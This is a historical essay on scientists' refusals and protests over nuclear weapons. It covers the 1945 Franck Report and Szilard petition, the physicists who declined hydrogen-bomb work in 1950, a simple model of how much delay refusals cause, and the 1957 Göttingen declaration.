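The Interim Committee had considered a demonstration before the Franck Report was written. According to OSTI, the Department of Energy's technical information office, Lawrence suggested one at the meeting on May 31. Von Hippel says that Compton raised it, and that the idea was Franck's. The others objected that the bomb might be a dud, that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and that the weapon would lose its shock value. On June 1 the committee recommended using the bomb as soon as possible and without warning, and Stimson told Truman of the recommendation on June 6.

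It is unclear whether the scientists in Chicago knew this. Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics* says Compton briefed them on the committee's findings, but Byers thinks he left out the advice on immediate use. The Franck Report supports her view, because it treats the question as still open.

Franck took the report to Washington with Compton and Compton's deputy, Norman Hilberry. They did not see Stimson. Von Hippel writes that he was out of town, while the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says that an aide lied about his absence. They left him the report with a covering note in which Compton complained that the report ignored the lives the bomb would probably save. He added that if nobody used the bomb in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what the next war would be like.

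Compton's complaint about lives was unfair. Franck's committee had considered the saving of American lives and written that it might not be worth the loss of trust. Byers suspects that Compton wanted to weaken the report's effect, but Compton also helped deliver it, and Burr notes that he urged Stimson to study it.

Compton then helped to answer it as one of the Scientific Panel's four members. On June 16, the panel told Stimson in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) that they could propose no technical demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They acknowledged that some colleagues disagreed, but sided with those who cared more about preventing war than about eliminating one weapon. They also said they had no special competence in political and military problems, much as Franck's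 committee had. According to Compton's memoirs, Lawrence was reluctant to endorse this advice.

The panel had little basis for its judgement about what would make Japan surrender. "We didn't know beans about the military situation," Oppenheimer said in later testimony quoted in a U.S. Army history (1957). The same history gives two further reasons against a demonstration. Groves expected to have only two bombs by August and thought he would need both, and nobody could be sure that a bomb dropped from an aircraft would explode.

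The Japanese could not have moved prisoners to a desert in New Mexico or shot down a plane there, so those objections applied only to a demonstration in Japan with advance notice. The possibility of a dud and the shortage of bombs were serious problems for any demonstration the United States announced beforehand.

On June 21 the Interim Committee reaffirmed its recommendation. The museum considers it uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the Franck Report, but Burr's documents include a June 26 memo in which Stimson's assistant, George Harrison, summarised its basic arguments for him. The next day Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the Navy and a member of the Interim Committee, wrote a dissent proposing that the United States warn Japan before using the bomb. He may have reached that view independently of the Chicago scientists.

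The Interim Committee adopted one idea that many of the scientists shared, recommending that Truman tell Stalin about the atomic project at the coming conference of allied leaders. The Scientific Panel had also asked for this, so Franck's committee can claim only part of the credit. Rabinowitch remembered feeling that "we were surrounded by a kind of soundproof wall".

### Szilard's petition

Szilard had already tried to reach the country's leaders without going through Compton. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt on his behalf that spring, but Roosevelt died before opening the letter. Szilard then met James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State. Byers recounts that Byrnes thought the bomb would make the Russians more manageable, and that Szilard left the meeting in despair.

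In July Szilard tried petitioning President Truman. The July 3 draft asked Truman not to use atomic bombs at all in the present phase of the war. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated July 17, the day after the test in New Mexico, was weaker. It asked him not to use the bombs unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused those terms. Szilard presumably softened the petition to attract signatures, since some colleagues had proposed conditions of their own.

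Szilard's petition was a much more moral appeal than the Franck Report. He told colleagues that he had deliberately left out arguments of expediency. He reminded them that many Americans blamed ordinary Germans for failing to protest, although those Germans could have been killed for protesting, while scientists in Chicago risked only the displeasure of their superiors. He did not expect to change the decision, but he wanted a large number of scientists on record against it.

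Seventy people at the Met Lab signed the petition, including Szilard, though the Army's history counts 64. Nickson was the only other member of Franck's committee to sign, so Byers is wrong to list Seaborg as a signer. The museum counts another 67 signatures at Oak Ridge. Gest's *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* says scientists there had held their own meetings about the political implications of atomic energy. The petition went to the War Department on July 24, but neither Truman nor Stimson saw it before Hiroshima.

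Signing may have carried more risk than Szilard suggested. Two undated lists in the same archive file classify the signers as "Important" or "Not Important" and record when many of them stopped working for the project. Gene Dannen, who published the names online, infers that officials used the lists for retaliation. That is plausible, but the lists alone do not prove that anyone lost a job for signing.

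### What the Chicago poll measured

Compton also had Farrington Daniels, who was running the laboratory under him, poll the staff. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported 150 votes on five options:

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
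| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", was ambiguous. It could have meant an explosion over an empty stretch of coast or an attack on a naval base with thousands of people in it, and voters may not all have had the same one in mind.

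The results can therefore be used to support almost any position. The Army's history reports that about two thirds wanted a preliminary demonstration. The share who wanted some kind of demonstration rises to 83 percent if it includes the 16 people who opposed military use. But 87 percent chose an option that allowed full use of the bomb, at least if Japan refused to surrender. Gizmodo quotes the writer JF Ptak, who remarked that people seemed able to stretch the numbers to fit their needs.

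Only 37 percent chose a demonstration outside Japan, the option closest to what Franck's committee had proposed. So the committee probably spoke for a minority even in Chicago, although most voters seem to have wanted to give Japan another chance to surrender before full use of the bomb.

The survey was also fairly rough. Section chiefs showed the questions to "some of the members" of their groups, so they could choose whom to ask, and Daniels left out two units. His memo, at least as transcribed, dates the vote to Thursday, July 18, but July 18 was a Wednesday.

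### Publication in 1946

The scientists were still not free to publish after the war ended. In August 1945 Szilard told the Army that, unless it objected, he would consider himself free to release his petition, and he offered the text to the journal *Science*. The Army reminded him that the Espionage Act still applied, and by August 25 he had to wire the editors that he could not release it.

Rabinowitch had more luck with the Franck Report. He asked the Army to declassify it in January 1946, while scientists in Chicago were campaigning for a law to put atomic energy under civilian control. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, found the Army's reply, which required eight changes. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which Rabinowitch had co-founded, printed the censored text on May 1, 1946.

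Some changes protected technical information. The censors removed references to thorium, which can be turned into bomb fuel, and changed the estimate of the bomb's destructive power from a million times that of a rocket bomb to a thousand times, perhaps to avoid hinting at the Super. Other changes were purely political. The censors cut the warning that a surprise attack might destroy all chance of an international agreement. They also crossed out a sentence so heavily that Wellerstein could not decipher it until he found another copy in 2014. The committee had apparently written that other countries might see the United States as a "nascent Germany" if it used the bomb early and without warning.

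The published text also lacks a passage in which the committee doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will to resist, a doubt that looked mistaken by 1946. Wellerstein does not include this cut among the Army's changes he describes, and he could not tell who made some of the other alterations, so the scientists may have removed the passage themselves.

*Prominent nuclear scientists did not recommend the atomic bombings of Japan* (Kutchesfahani, 2020) calls the report the seminal document on nuclear arms control. The paper appeared in the *Bulletin*, which has some interest in its co-founder's reputation, but the judgement is a common one. The report owes much of its standing to its date, because many people warned of an arms race after Hiroshima but few could show in writing that they had done so beforehand. An officer who handled Rabinowitch's request noted that most of the information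 was already public, and that the scientists wanted to show they had recognised the problems before the bombs fell.

Rabinowitch could also keep the report in circulation, because he edited the *Bulletin* until he died in 1973. He and Szilard both later took part in Pugwash.

### Which predictions came true

The committee was right that secrecy would not last. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, at the slow end of the committee's estimate. Soviet scientists also found enough uranium, as the committee had expected. Groves, who had tried hard to control the world's supplies of ore, was wrong about this.

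The Franck Report was less accurate about how quickly the Soviet Union would catch up. According to von Hippel, in early 1956 the United States had between 4,000 and 5,000 fission bombs and the Soviet Union had about a tenth as many. The American stockpile passed 30,000 warheads by the mid-1960s, and the Soviet Union took another two decades to reach that level.

An arms race followed the bombing of Japan, and Hiroshima seems to have accelerated it. Stalin had not given his bomb project high priority before August 1945, but afterwards he put his secret police chief in charge and gave it whatever it needed. But the committee's recommendation also depended on the claim that restraint would have improved the chances of avoiding a race. The historian David Holloway, whom von Hippel quotes, believes that Stalin would have wanted a bomb whatever the Americans did. Von Hippel replies that the race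 need not have become so large, since Stalin died in 1953 and his successors were less paranoid. That may be true, but it concerns American policy in the 1950s more than how the United States revealed the bomb.

International control failed, as the committee feared. It is much harder to show that Hiroshima was the cause, because the Soviet government had plenty of other reasons to distrust an American plan.

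The committee was most clearly wrong about deterrence. It thought that without an agreement the United States could protect itself only by dispersing its cities, because bombers would be an unreliable means of retaliation. The country neither reached an agreement nor dispersed its cities, and no one has yet attacked it with nuclear weapons. The committee did not foresee missiles in submarines and underground silos, which made retaliation much harder to prevent.

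Japan surrendered within days of the bombing of Nagasaki. The Soviet Union had also just declared war on Japan, and historians still argue about whether that or the bombs mattered more, so the committee's doubts about the first bombs' effect were not absurd. But they were a weak basis for advising a government that was preparing an invasion.

### Would leaving have helped?

If the seven had resigned in June 1945, officials would probably have listened to them even less, because they would have lost even their poor route to Stimson through Compton. Their departure would not have delayed the bomb much, since Chicago had finished most of its work.

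When Franck resigned in protest in 1933, newspapers in America, Britain, the Netherlands and Italy reported it, and he received many letters of support. The protest did not change the law, and 42 Göttingen lecturers signed a letter calling his resignation tantamount to sabotage. In 1945, by contrast, Franck could not have explained a resignation to a newspaper without breaking the Espionage Act.

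A joint resignation would have been harder to ignore. Byers quotes a record from March 1945 in which Groves said that flinching from using the bomb would make "a complete mess" of everything, including the reputations of those who had authorised the work. Losing both a Nobel laureate and the head of the plutonium chemistry team would have worried him, but he would probably have treated it as a security problem. He already had Szilard under surveillance, and the Interim Committee had discussed "undesirable scientists" on May 31.

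Staying did not get the seven much of a hearing either. Szilard met Byrnes but could not persuade him, because Byrnes welcomed the advantage over Russia that worried Szilard. Franck had bargained for access to the highest level but left his report with an assistant. The scientists on the panel had much better access, but they gave advice the Interim Committee was already inclined to take, so their case does not show that access would have been enough to reverse the decision.

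Staying mattered more after the war, because the seven had written a secret report while still working on the project, and Rabinowitch could later ask the Army to release it. Rotblat had left no comparable record of his reasons. The seven had helped to build the bomb, which might have weakened their moral standing to criticise its use, but later admirers such as Kutchesfahani do not seem to hold it against them.

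## Physicists who declined to work on the hydrogen bomb

Franck's committee could only object to a bomb its members had already helped to build. Physicists had a better chance to refuse in 1950, when Truman announced work on the hydrogen bomb before anyone knew how to make one. Most had returned to universities by then, so they could usually refuse by staying where they were. Several turned Los Alamos down, and its director complained to Washington about the shortage of physicists. But their refusals probably did little to delay the bomb. Los Alamos spent 1950 on a design that did not work, and Hans Bethe, whose refusal is the best documented, was taking part by that summer.

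### Advising against the bomb

After the Soviet test of August 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) asked its General Advisory Committee whether the United States should pursue the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. Eight of the committee's nine members met in Washington at the end of October, with Oppenheimer in the chair. They unanimously opposed an all-out effort, although they gave a determined attempt a better than even chance of success within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

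They disagreed about how firmly to renounce the weapon. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted an unqualified commitment never to build it. They warned that it might become a weapon of genocide, and argued that the existing atomic bombs would be enough for reprisals if the Soviets ever used a hydrogen bomb. Fermi and Rabi proposed a weaker commitment, though they condemned the Super more harshly, as "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the President to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it, and thought the pledge could work without inspectors because instruments would probably detect another country's test. Galison and Bernstein point out that Fermi and Rabi's renunciation was conditional on Soviet restraint.

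The committee's advice was not a refusal to work. In the same report, it recommended studying how to produce more bomb material and asked for atomic weapons for use on the battlefield. It also strongly favoured the "booster", a fission bomb containing a little fusion fuel, if tests went well. When Truman overruled the committee in January 1950, some members asked whether they should resign, and David Lilienthal, the AEC's outgoing chairman, urged them to stay. Fermi then went to Los Alamos and worked on calculations for the weapon he had called evil, and Rabi later consulted for a related project at Princeton.

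Rabi saw that advising on the hydrogen bomb was different from refusing to work on it. According to Lilienthal's diary, Rabi told the October meeting that the government would decide to go ahead and that the only question was who would be willing to join.

### Changes of mind

Most of the leading physicists changed their minds about the hydrogen bomb at least once between 1942 and 1952. In September 1945, weeks after Hiroshima, Arthur Compton wrote that he and the rest of the wartime Scientific Panel would "prefer defeat in war to a victory" won with the hydrogen bomb. By 1947 or 1948 he was urging the government to get the weapon before anyone else did. The table lists the positions of five others over the same years, as Galison and Bernstein describe them.

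| Physicist | During the war | September 1945 | 1947–48 | Late 1949 | 1951–52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppenheimer | Recommended postwar work | Opposed it | Reluctantly supported it | Opposed it | Accepted the new design |
| Fermi | Recommended postwar work | Opposed it | Urged it | Opposed it, unless the Soviets went ahead | Had given technical help |
| Lawrence | Recommended it | Opposed it | Paid it little attention | Campaigned for it | Supported it |
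| Bethe | Raised no objection | Raised no objection | Raised no objection | Opposed it | Worked on it |
| Teller | Supported it | Supported it | Supported it | Campaigned for it | Co-invented the new design |

Only Edward Teller, the Hungarian-born physicist who had pressed for the Super since 1942, never wavered. The others mostly changed their views in response to the bombing of Japan, the failure of international control, the Soviet test, the Korean War and finally a design that looked as if it would work. So a physicist who turned down the work in early 1950 may not have been a pacifist, or even had a settled view of the Super. Bethe, for example, had taken out a patent on it in 1949.

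### Bethe says no

Bethe had run the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos during the war, and Teller wanted him back. In October 1949 Teller visited him at Cornell, then told Luis Alvarez, a Berkeley physicist campaigning for the hydrogen bomb, that they could count on Bethe. Oppenheimer also reported that month that Bethe was seriously considering returning full-time.

Bethe changed his mind about working on the hydrogen bomb after talking to his friends Victor Weisskopf and George Placzek. He and Weisskopf tried to imagine a war fought with hydrogen bombs, and agreed that even a victory would not leave a world they wanted to preserve.

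On February 14, 1950, two weeks after Truman's announcement, he explained his refusal in a letter to Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos. He wrote that developing the weapon was "morally wrong and unwise for our national security" and that he would not discuss it at all, though he might decide differently if war broke out.

That spring, Bethe (1950) explained his objection to the public in *The Hydrogen Bomb*. He argued that America's quarrel with the Soviet Union was mainly about means. Americans could hardly object to a fair share for every worker, but they did object to labour camps and the suppression of free speech. If the United States won a war by mass slaughter, he argued, people would remember how it had won rather than the ideals it had fought for. He also doubted that the weapon was much use, because Russia had few targets large enough to need one, while many of America's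 big cities lay near the sea, within reach of submarines.

Bethe accepted one reason for building the hydrogen bomb, which was to deter the Soviets from using theirs. This is hard to reconcile with refusing to help, since somebody would have to build the deterrent. His answer was presumably that ordinary atomic bombs would deter the Soviets well enough, as he argued in the same article. Even so, his refusal rested partly on a strategic judgement that events could change.

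### The twelve physicists' statement

Bethe and Weisskopf had already issued a public statement with ten other physicists at the end of a professional meeting in New York in early February. The signatories declared that no nation had the right to use a hydrogen bomb, "no matter how righteous its cause", and asked the United States to promise never to use it first.

The physicists who signed the statement did not refuse to work on the hydrogen bomb or ask anyone else to refuse, as some later groups of scientists would. They even gave a justification for the project, writing that the only acceptable reason to develop the bomb was to prevent its use. A physicist could have signed the statement and then worked on the bomb at Los Alamos without contradicting himself.

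The twelve also complained that the press had printed much misinformation. On the same page of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Oppenheimer (1950), in *Fateful Decision*, called it a grave danger that officials had made such decisions on the basis of secret facts. He was repeating what he had said on television on February 12, when he appeared with Bethe, Einstein and Lilienthal. Truman watched the programme and told Lilienthal that the country needed men of great intellect but had to balance them with other kinds of people.

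The campaign may have had more effect on the public. At the end of January, Americans were almost evenly divided on whether to seek international control before going ahead with the bomb. By March, 68 percent wanted to try for control first and 23 percent did not, though most expected the attempt to fail. Polls cannot show how much the physicists contributed to this shift. But on March 10 Truman secretly ordered preparations for producing the weapon, partly because of the news that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had spied for the Soviet Union.

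### Recruiting in 1950 and 1951

On March 27, 1950, Bradbury cabled the AEC about his shortage of theorists. Galison and Bernstein quote his complaint about the lack of enthusiasm among "Oppie, Bethe, Weisskopf and others whom they influence". He wanted four young theorists from the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which Oppenheimer directed, and asked whether Oppenheimer could be persuaded to be more than neutral. Bradbury reported that Julian Schwinger, at Harvard, "won't come as things stand now" but might if Conant told him it was appropriate. In a letter to Alvarez two days earlier, Bradbury had described Richard Feynman as "pretty definitely 'no'".

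John Wheeler, who had taught Feynman at Princeton, tried again to recruit him a year later. Wheeler had set up a hydrogen bomb group at Princeton because so few theorists would move to New Mexico. In March 1951 he wrote to Feynman that there was at least a 40 percent chance of war by September, and that Feynman would make a bigger difference in the group than anywhere else in the country. Feynman was planning to spend the year in Brazil, and he declined.

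Bradbury did not record why Schwinger and Feynman declined, so it is unclear whether they were conscientious objectors. Schwinger seems not to have had an absolute objection if a word from his university's president might have persuaded him. Feynman may have objected to the bomb, or he may have preferred Brazil and his own physics. Universities were also reluctant to release their best people.

The evidence is better for Weisskopf, who seems to have refused for the reasons he gave. *The G-Men and the H-Bomb* (Schneir and Schneir) quotes a 1950 FBI report that Los Alamos officials had tried to persuade him to return, but that he would take no part while atomic weapons were the main goal. He had also argued the case with Bethe in private and signed the statement in February.

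Wheeler himself nearly declined. He was on sabbatical in Europe when the AEC asked him to join, and he mentioned his doubts to Niels Bohr over breakfast in Copenhagen. Bohr asked whether he imagined that Europe would be free of Soviet control without the bomb, and Wheeler left for Los Alamos. Bohr had warned Rotblat about a nuclear arms race six years earlier, so he may have helped persuade Rotblat to leave weapons work as well as Wheeler to join it.

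### Why Bethe went back

War broke out in Korea in June 1950, four months after Bethe's letter to Bradbury, and Chinese troops entered it late in the year. Bethe had said that a war might change his decision, and this one did. In *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb*, written in 1954, Bethe (1982) recalled that he began to take part in the summer of 1950, hoping to prove that nobody could make the weapon. If he succeeded, the proof would apply to the Soviets too, and both countries would be safer.

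Bethe's hope that the hydrogen bomb could not be built was reasonable in 1950, because the calculations were going badly. It lasted until the spring of 1951, when Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that looked practical. Bethe then helped in earnest, arguing that "once one is engaged in a race, one clearly must endeavor to win it". Galison and Bernstein date the start of his consulting closer to the new design than to the outbreak of the Korean War, so he probably contributed little in 1950.

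The Korean War did not weaken Bethe's argument about means and ends. If killing millions of civilians would have discredited the American cause in April 1950, it would still have done so after the war began. He could work on the bomb without contradicting himself if he thought of it as a deterrent, the one purpose he had allowed. He continued to call its development a calamity while he worked on it.

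The new design had a similar effect on the advisory committee. Oppenheimer called it "technically sweet", and Bethe quotes testimony from the 1954 security hearing that the committee would never have opposed the programme if this design had been proposed in 1949. That is hard to reconcile with the language of 1949, because a bomb that is easier to build is no less a weapon of genocide. Some of the opposition was evidently technical, and once the technical objections were gone, several opponents accepted the programme despite their moral objections.

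Schneir and Schneir suggest that the physicists also kept silent because the FBI frightened them. In the spring of 1950 the bureau was investigating scores of scientists and technicians as possible spies, including Bethe, Weisskopf and Feynman. Lewis Strauss, who had pressed for the bomb as an AEC commissioner, wanted to show Bethe part of Fuchs's confession to "straighten Bethe out". That July, in the home of one of Bethe's acquaintances, agents found a baby book that recorded a silver present from him. They treated the gift as a link to the Rosenberg spy case.

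An investigation like that could make anyone more careful about what he said in public. It explains less well why Bethe returned to work, since he had said before any of this happened that he would make an exception for war. Feynman was also under suspicion and still declined in 1951. The FBI suspected Teller and Alvarez too, and they would probably have supported the bomb anyway.

Opposing the bomb as an adviser was riskier than refusing to work on it. Several chemists who favoured the Super wrote to Truman in 1952 asking him to drop Oppenheimer from the committee, and Truman let the terms of Oppenheimer, Conant and a third opponent, Lee DuBridge, expire. Two years later Oppenheimer lost his security clearance after a hearing at which his opposition to the Super was a central charge, though his left-wing past also counted against him. One of the chemists had told the FBI that Oppenheimer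 had persuaded other scientists not to work on the project. Bethe, who had declined to work on it, kept his clearance. In 1953 he chaired the committee that analysed the fallout from a Soviet test, and he later became an influential adviser on arms control.

### Did the refusals slow the bomb?

Bradbury and Teller both complained that the advisory committee's attitude hurt recruiting. Wheeler told Feynman he found the shortage of people who could assess ideas and sketch designs "terrifying". In March 1950 Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, suggested publishing documents from the Fuchs case because they might persuade scientists to join the project.

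But the laboratory's staff shortage was brief. According to Bethe, the Theoretical Division grew from 22 scientists to 35 during 1950. When he visited around April 1 to defend the advisory committee's position, he met "almost universal hostility" and found the whole laboratory working at high speed.

The bigger problem was the design. *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) describes the original Super as a cylinder of liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. A fission bomb would heat part of the deuterium until its nuclei fused, and the heat from that reaction would spread through the rest. The fission bomb alone was not hot enough to ignite deuterium, so the designers planned to add some tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen that ignites more easily. Making one kilogram of tritium in a reactor used neutrons that could have made about 70 kilograms of plutonium, enough for more than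 a dozen atomic bombs.

Soon after Truman's decision, Ulam and his assistant Cornelius Everett calculated that a hydrogen bomb would need far more tritium than Teller's group had assumed. That summer Ulam and Fermi found that, even if the bomb were ignited, the reaction would probably die out, because the deuterium would lose heat faster than it produced it. By November the AEC's new chairman was telling Congress that one hydrogen bomb might mean giving up 100 to 150 ordinary atomic bombs.

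On March 9, 1951, Teller and Ulam reported a new approach, which was to compress the fuel before it burned. Compressed fuel loses heat more slowly, so the reaction can sustain itself without large amounts of tritium. Ulam thought of compressing the fuel with the shock wave from a fission bomb, and Teller proposed using the bomb's radiation. The United States tested the idea on November 1, 1952, in a house-sized device codenamed Mike.

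The Mike test came 33 months after Truman's announcement. For the first 13 of those months, Los Alamos had no workable design, and extra physicists would mostly have worked on the wrong design. Bethe's refusal fell entirely within that period. After March 1951 the laboratory needed only about 20 months, and by then much of the opposition had faded.

Bethe argued that putting more people on the project earlier would not have helped. He thought the new design had come from a series of accidents and a flash of inspiration that nobody could have scheduled. He added that the project needed better fission bombs and faster computers, and had neither until about 1951. Teller disagreed, telling the 1954 hearing that the bomb could have been ready about four years sooner if Oppenheimer had lent his moral support in 1945. He presented the new design as a natural outgrowth of earlier work.

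Both men had an interest in the answer. Bethe was defending Oppenheimer against the charge of delay, so he praised Teller's genius. Teller was justifying years of complaints about the laboratory, which meant playing down his own brilliance. Bethe's version fits the events of 1950 better. But if the project depended on inspiration, the number of inspired people working on it mattered a good deal, and Feynman and Schwinger were two of the best theorists of their generation. Bethe also told Hirsch and Mathews that the calculations that ruled out the first design "could have been done earlier", because the data already existed. A few more good theorists might have found the flaw in 1948 and started looking for an alternative.

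The refusals of 1950 may therefore have delayed the project by some months, but probably not years. Even Teller, the most impatient person involved, asked in 1951 for a test only four to six months earlier than Los Alamos had proposed.

Fermi, who opposed the bomb, helped to show that the first design would fail. He had told the advisory committee in 1947 that the work needed someone with Teller's ability but "a high degree of pessimism". If every pessimist had stayed away, the enthusiasts might have kept working on the first design for longer. So a sceptic who joined the project could have speeded it up by finding mistakes, even if he hoped, like Bethe, to prove the bomb impossible.

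### "If you yourself won't work on it"

Supporters of the bomb answered those who refused to work on it by arguing that somebody else would build it. Teller told Fermi in October 1945, "If the development is possible, it is out of our powers to prevent it." Ulam wrote in his memoirs that it was conceited to believe nobody could build the bomb "if you yourself won't work on it". He added that it was safer to leave such questions to scientists than to demagogues or well-meaning politicians who did not understand them.

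Their argument is weaker than it sounds. Teller conceded in the same letter that opponents could delay the bomb by some years, which is a considerable effect. By February 1950 he was asking Oppenheimer to tell young theorists "just how badly we need more physicists". He would not have needed to ask if someone else would always have done the work. Recruiters exaggerate, but Teller and Wheeler can hardly have believed that one good theorist made no difference.

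The argument that someone else would do the work is stronger when that someone is another country. Bethe thought that once Truman had announced the programme, the Soviets had no choice but to follow. They had already begun their own thermonuclear work by 1949, so American physicists could not have prevented it by refusing to work on the bomb in 1950.

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known version of the problem in 1973, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*. George, a chemist with a new doctorate, poor health and small children, cannot find work. An older colleague offers him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The colleague points out that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the job will otherwise go to a man with no scruples, who will probably push the research faster. If only the results matter,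 George should take the job, because he would feed his family and slow the research a little.

Williams thought this was the wrong answer for George, reached by the wrong kind of reasoning. He held that people are specially responsible for what they do themselves, rather than for what others will do if they don't. Asking George to drop his deepest commitments whenever someone else's plans make that useful attacks his integrity. This argument defends refusing even when it changes nothing, but it does not show that refusing will do any good, and it may be little consolation to someone who cares mainly about preventing the weapons.

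Jonathan Glover, another British philosopher, challenged the excuse more directly in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He imagined a hundred armed bandits raiding a village, each stealing one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The bandits then develop consciences, and on the next raid each takes a single bean from every bowl. No bandit makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that tiny harms count in proportion to their size, and that people cannot escape blame by dividing a large harm into many tiny ones.

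This is a good answer to a physicist who says that his own contribution to the bomb is too small to matter. It is a weaker answer to George, because if he refuses, another man will do the same harm or more. Glover thought that people in such cases should consider the side effects of their actions, including the effect on others. In his cable, for example, Bradbury worried about Bethe and Weisskopf partly because of the people they influenced, and a replacement for Bethe would not have had the same influence.

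Williams stipulated that a keener chemist would take the job if George refused, whereas Los Alamos could find other theorists but none equal to Bethe. Bethe also had a secure professorship, so he gave up much less by refusing than George would have.

### How much delay could a refusal cause?

A small calculation shows what the argument depends on. All the numbers in it are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy, and they are not estimates for Los Alamos. Suppose a project needs 1,200 units of theoretical work, and its full staff would do 40 units a month, so it would take 30 months. Some of the staff refuse to join, and the laboratory replaces some of them with people who each do one unit a month. With *n* refusers who would each have done *s* units a month, and *m* replacements:

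Delay in months = 1,200 ÷ (40 − *n* × *s* + *m*) − 30

| Refusers (*n*) | Replacements (*m*) | Monthly work of each refuser (*s*) | Work done per month | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 40 | None |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 39 | 0.8 months |
| 10 | 8 | 1 | 38 | 1.6 months |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 32 | 7.5 months |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 38 | 1.6 months |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 28 | 12.9 months |

Ulam's point holds in the top row, where one ordinary physicist refuses and an equally good one takes the job. It fails when many people refuse at once and the laboratory cannot replace them all, or when the refuser is exceptionally good. If a physicist who would have done the work of three people refuses, the project takes 1.6 months longer even though the laboratory replaces him. Ten ordinary refusers cause the same delay when the laboratory replaces eight of them.

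The formula assumes that progress is limited by labour, but in 1950 Los Alamos was held up by the lack of an idea. If we make another assumption, that each of six suitable physicists has a 2 percent chance of finding the idea in any given month, they will need about 8.8 months on average. If one refuses and nobody replaces him, the other five will need about 10.4 months, an average delay of 1.6 months. In practice his refusal might cause no delay, or it might delay the project by years if he was the one who would have found the idea. If the project also has to wait for computers or better fission bombs, as Bethe said it did, some or all of that delay disappears.

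In 1952 a State Department panel that included Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush tried to prevent the Mike test, hoping that the United States and the Soviet Union could first agree to ban such tests. The panel found no support in Washington. If refusals had postponed the test by a few more months, the delay would have mattered only if officials had used it to seek an agreement, and the same officials probably would not have done so.

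## Public pledges by groups of scientists

Bethe wrote privately to Los Alamos to refuse work on the hydrogen bomb, but other scientists have refused as a group and in public, sometimes before anyone had asked them to build anything. The best-known group is the eighteen West Germans who signed the Göttingen declaration of April 1957. They embarrassed their government in an election year, but allied governments probably did much more to keep West Germany from getting its own bomb. In the 1980s, thousands of academics in the United States pledged to refuse money for missile defence research, but nobody seems to have shown that this harmed the programme.

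### Refusing together

A government that wants a bomb can easily punish one scientist who refuses to work on it, and may easily find a replacement, but it can hardly dismiss most of the country's reactor experts if they refuse together.

A joint refusal also lets each person's decision depend on the others'. Suppose ten physicists would all prefer not to build a weapon, but each will refuse only if at least six others do. If they decide separately, each may expect the rest to give in, and all ten take the job. An organiser can collect names privately and publish them only when there are seven, so that nobody has to refuse publicly before the others.

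Outsiders can treat the number of names on a pledge as evidence. They might dismiss one dissenting physicist as a crank, but not most of a physics department. However, a pledge is easier to sign when friends have signed it, and if people sign for that reason, eighteen signatures are weaker evidence than eighteen independent judgements.

### The Göttingen declaration

Konrad Adenauer's government had promised in the mid-1950s not to make nuclear weapons on West German soil, but it had not ruled out acquiring them. Franz Josef Strauss, who became defence minister in October 1956, wanted tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons for the new West German army. Over wine after committee meetings, he had also indicated to several physicists that he wanted weapons under national control. They worried that he would ask them to build the weapons, and that they would look like traitors if they waited until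 then to refuse. In November 1956 the physicists on an official advisory group wrote to him that none of them would help, and that they would speak out if the government tried to acquire such weapons.

Strauss met them in January 1957. He berated them and threatened them with the treason law, then told them that the government did not want a national nuclear force either. Afterwards, Hahn, Heisenberg and his friend Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker wanted to make a public statement, but Hans Kopfermann, Otto Haxel, Heinz Maier-Leibnitz and Wolfgang Gentner thought the letter was enough.

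Adenauer unintentionally settled their argument on April 5, when he told reporters that tactical weapons were "nothing more than the development of the artillery" and that the army should have them (translated in Kuoppamäki, *50 Years of Anti-Nuke*, 2007). Weizsäcker had been waiting for such an opportunity. *Protest der Physiker* (Lorenz, 2011) quotes his later admission that he smiled and thought, "Now I'll get my public declaration!" He and the Munich physicist Walther Gerlach telephoned and wrote to colleagues, then won over more of them at a conference in Bad Nauheim. Of the four who had preferred silence, only Gentner did not sign. Lorenz doubts that the group would have agreed without Adenauer's provocation.

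Hahn released the text on April 12. The eighteen signatories included Hahn and Strassmann, who had discovered fission, and Max Born, who had stayed out of the Allied bomb project. The others were Heisenberg, Weizsäcker, Gerlach, Max von Laue, Fritz Bopp, Rudolf Fleischmann, Haxel, Kopfermann, Maier-Leibnitz, Josef Mattauch, Friedrich-Adolf Paneth, Wolfgang Paul (whom some versions confuse with Wolfgang Pauli), Wolfgang Riezler, Wilhelm Walcher and Karl Wirtz. Only four worked in Göttingen. According to Lorenz, all but two had taken part in Germany's wartime uranium research.

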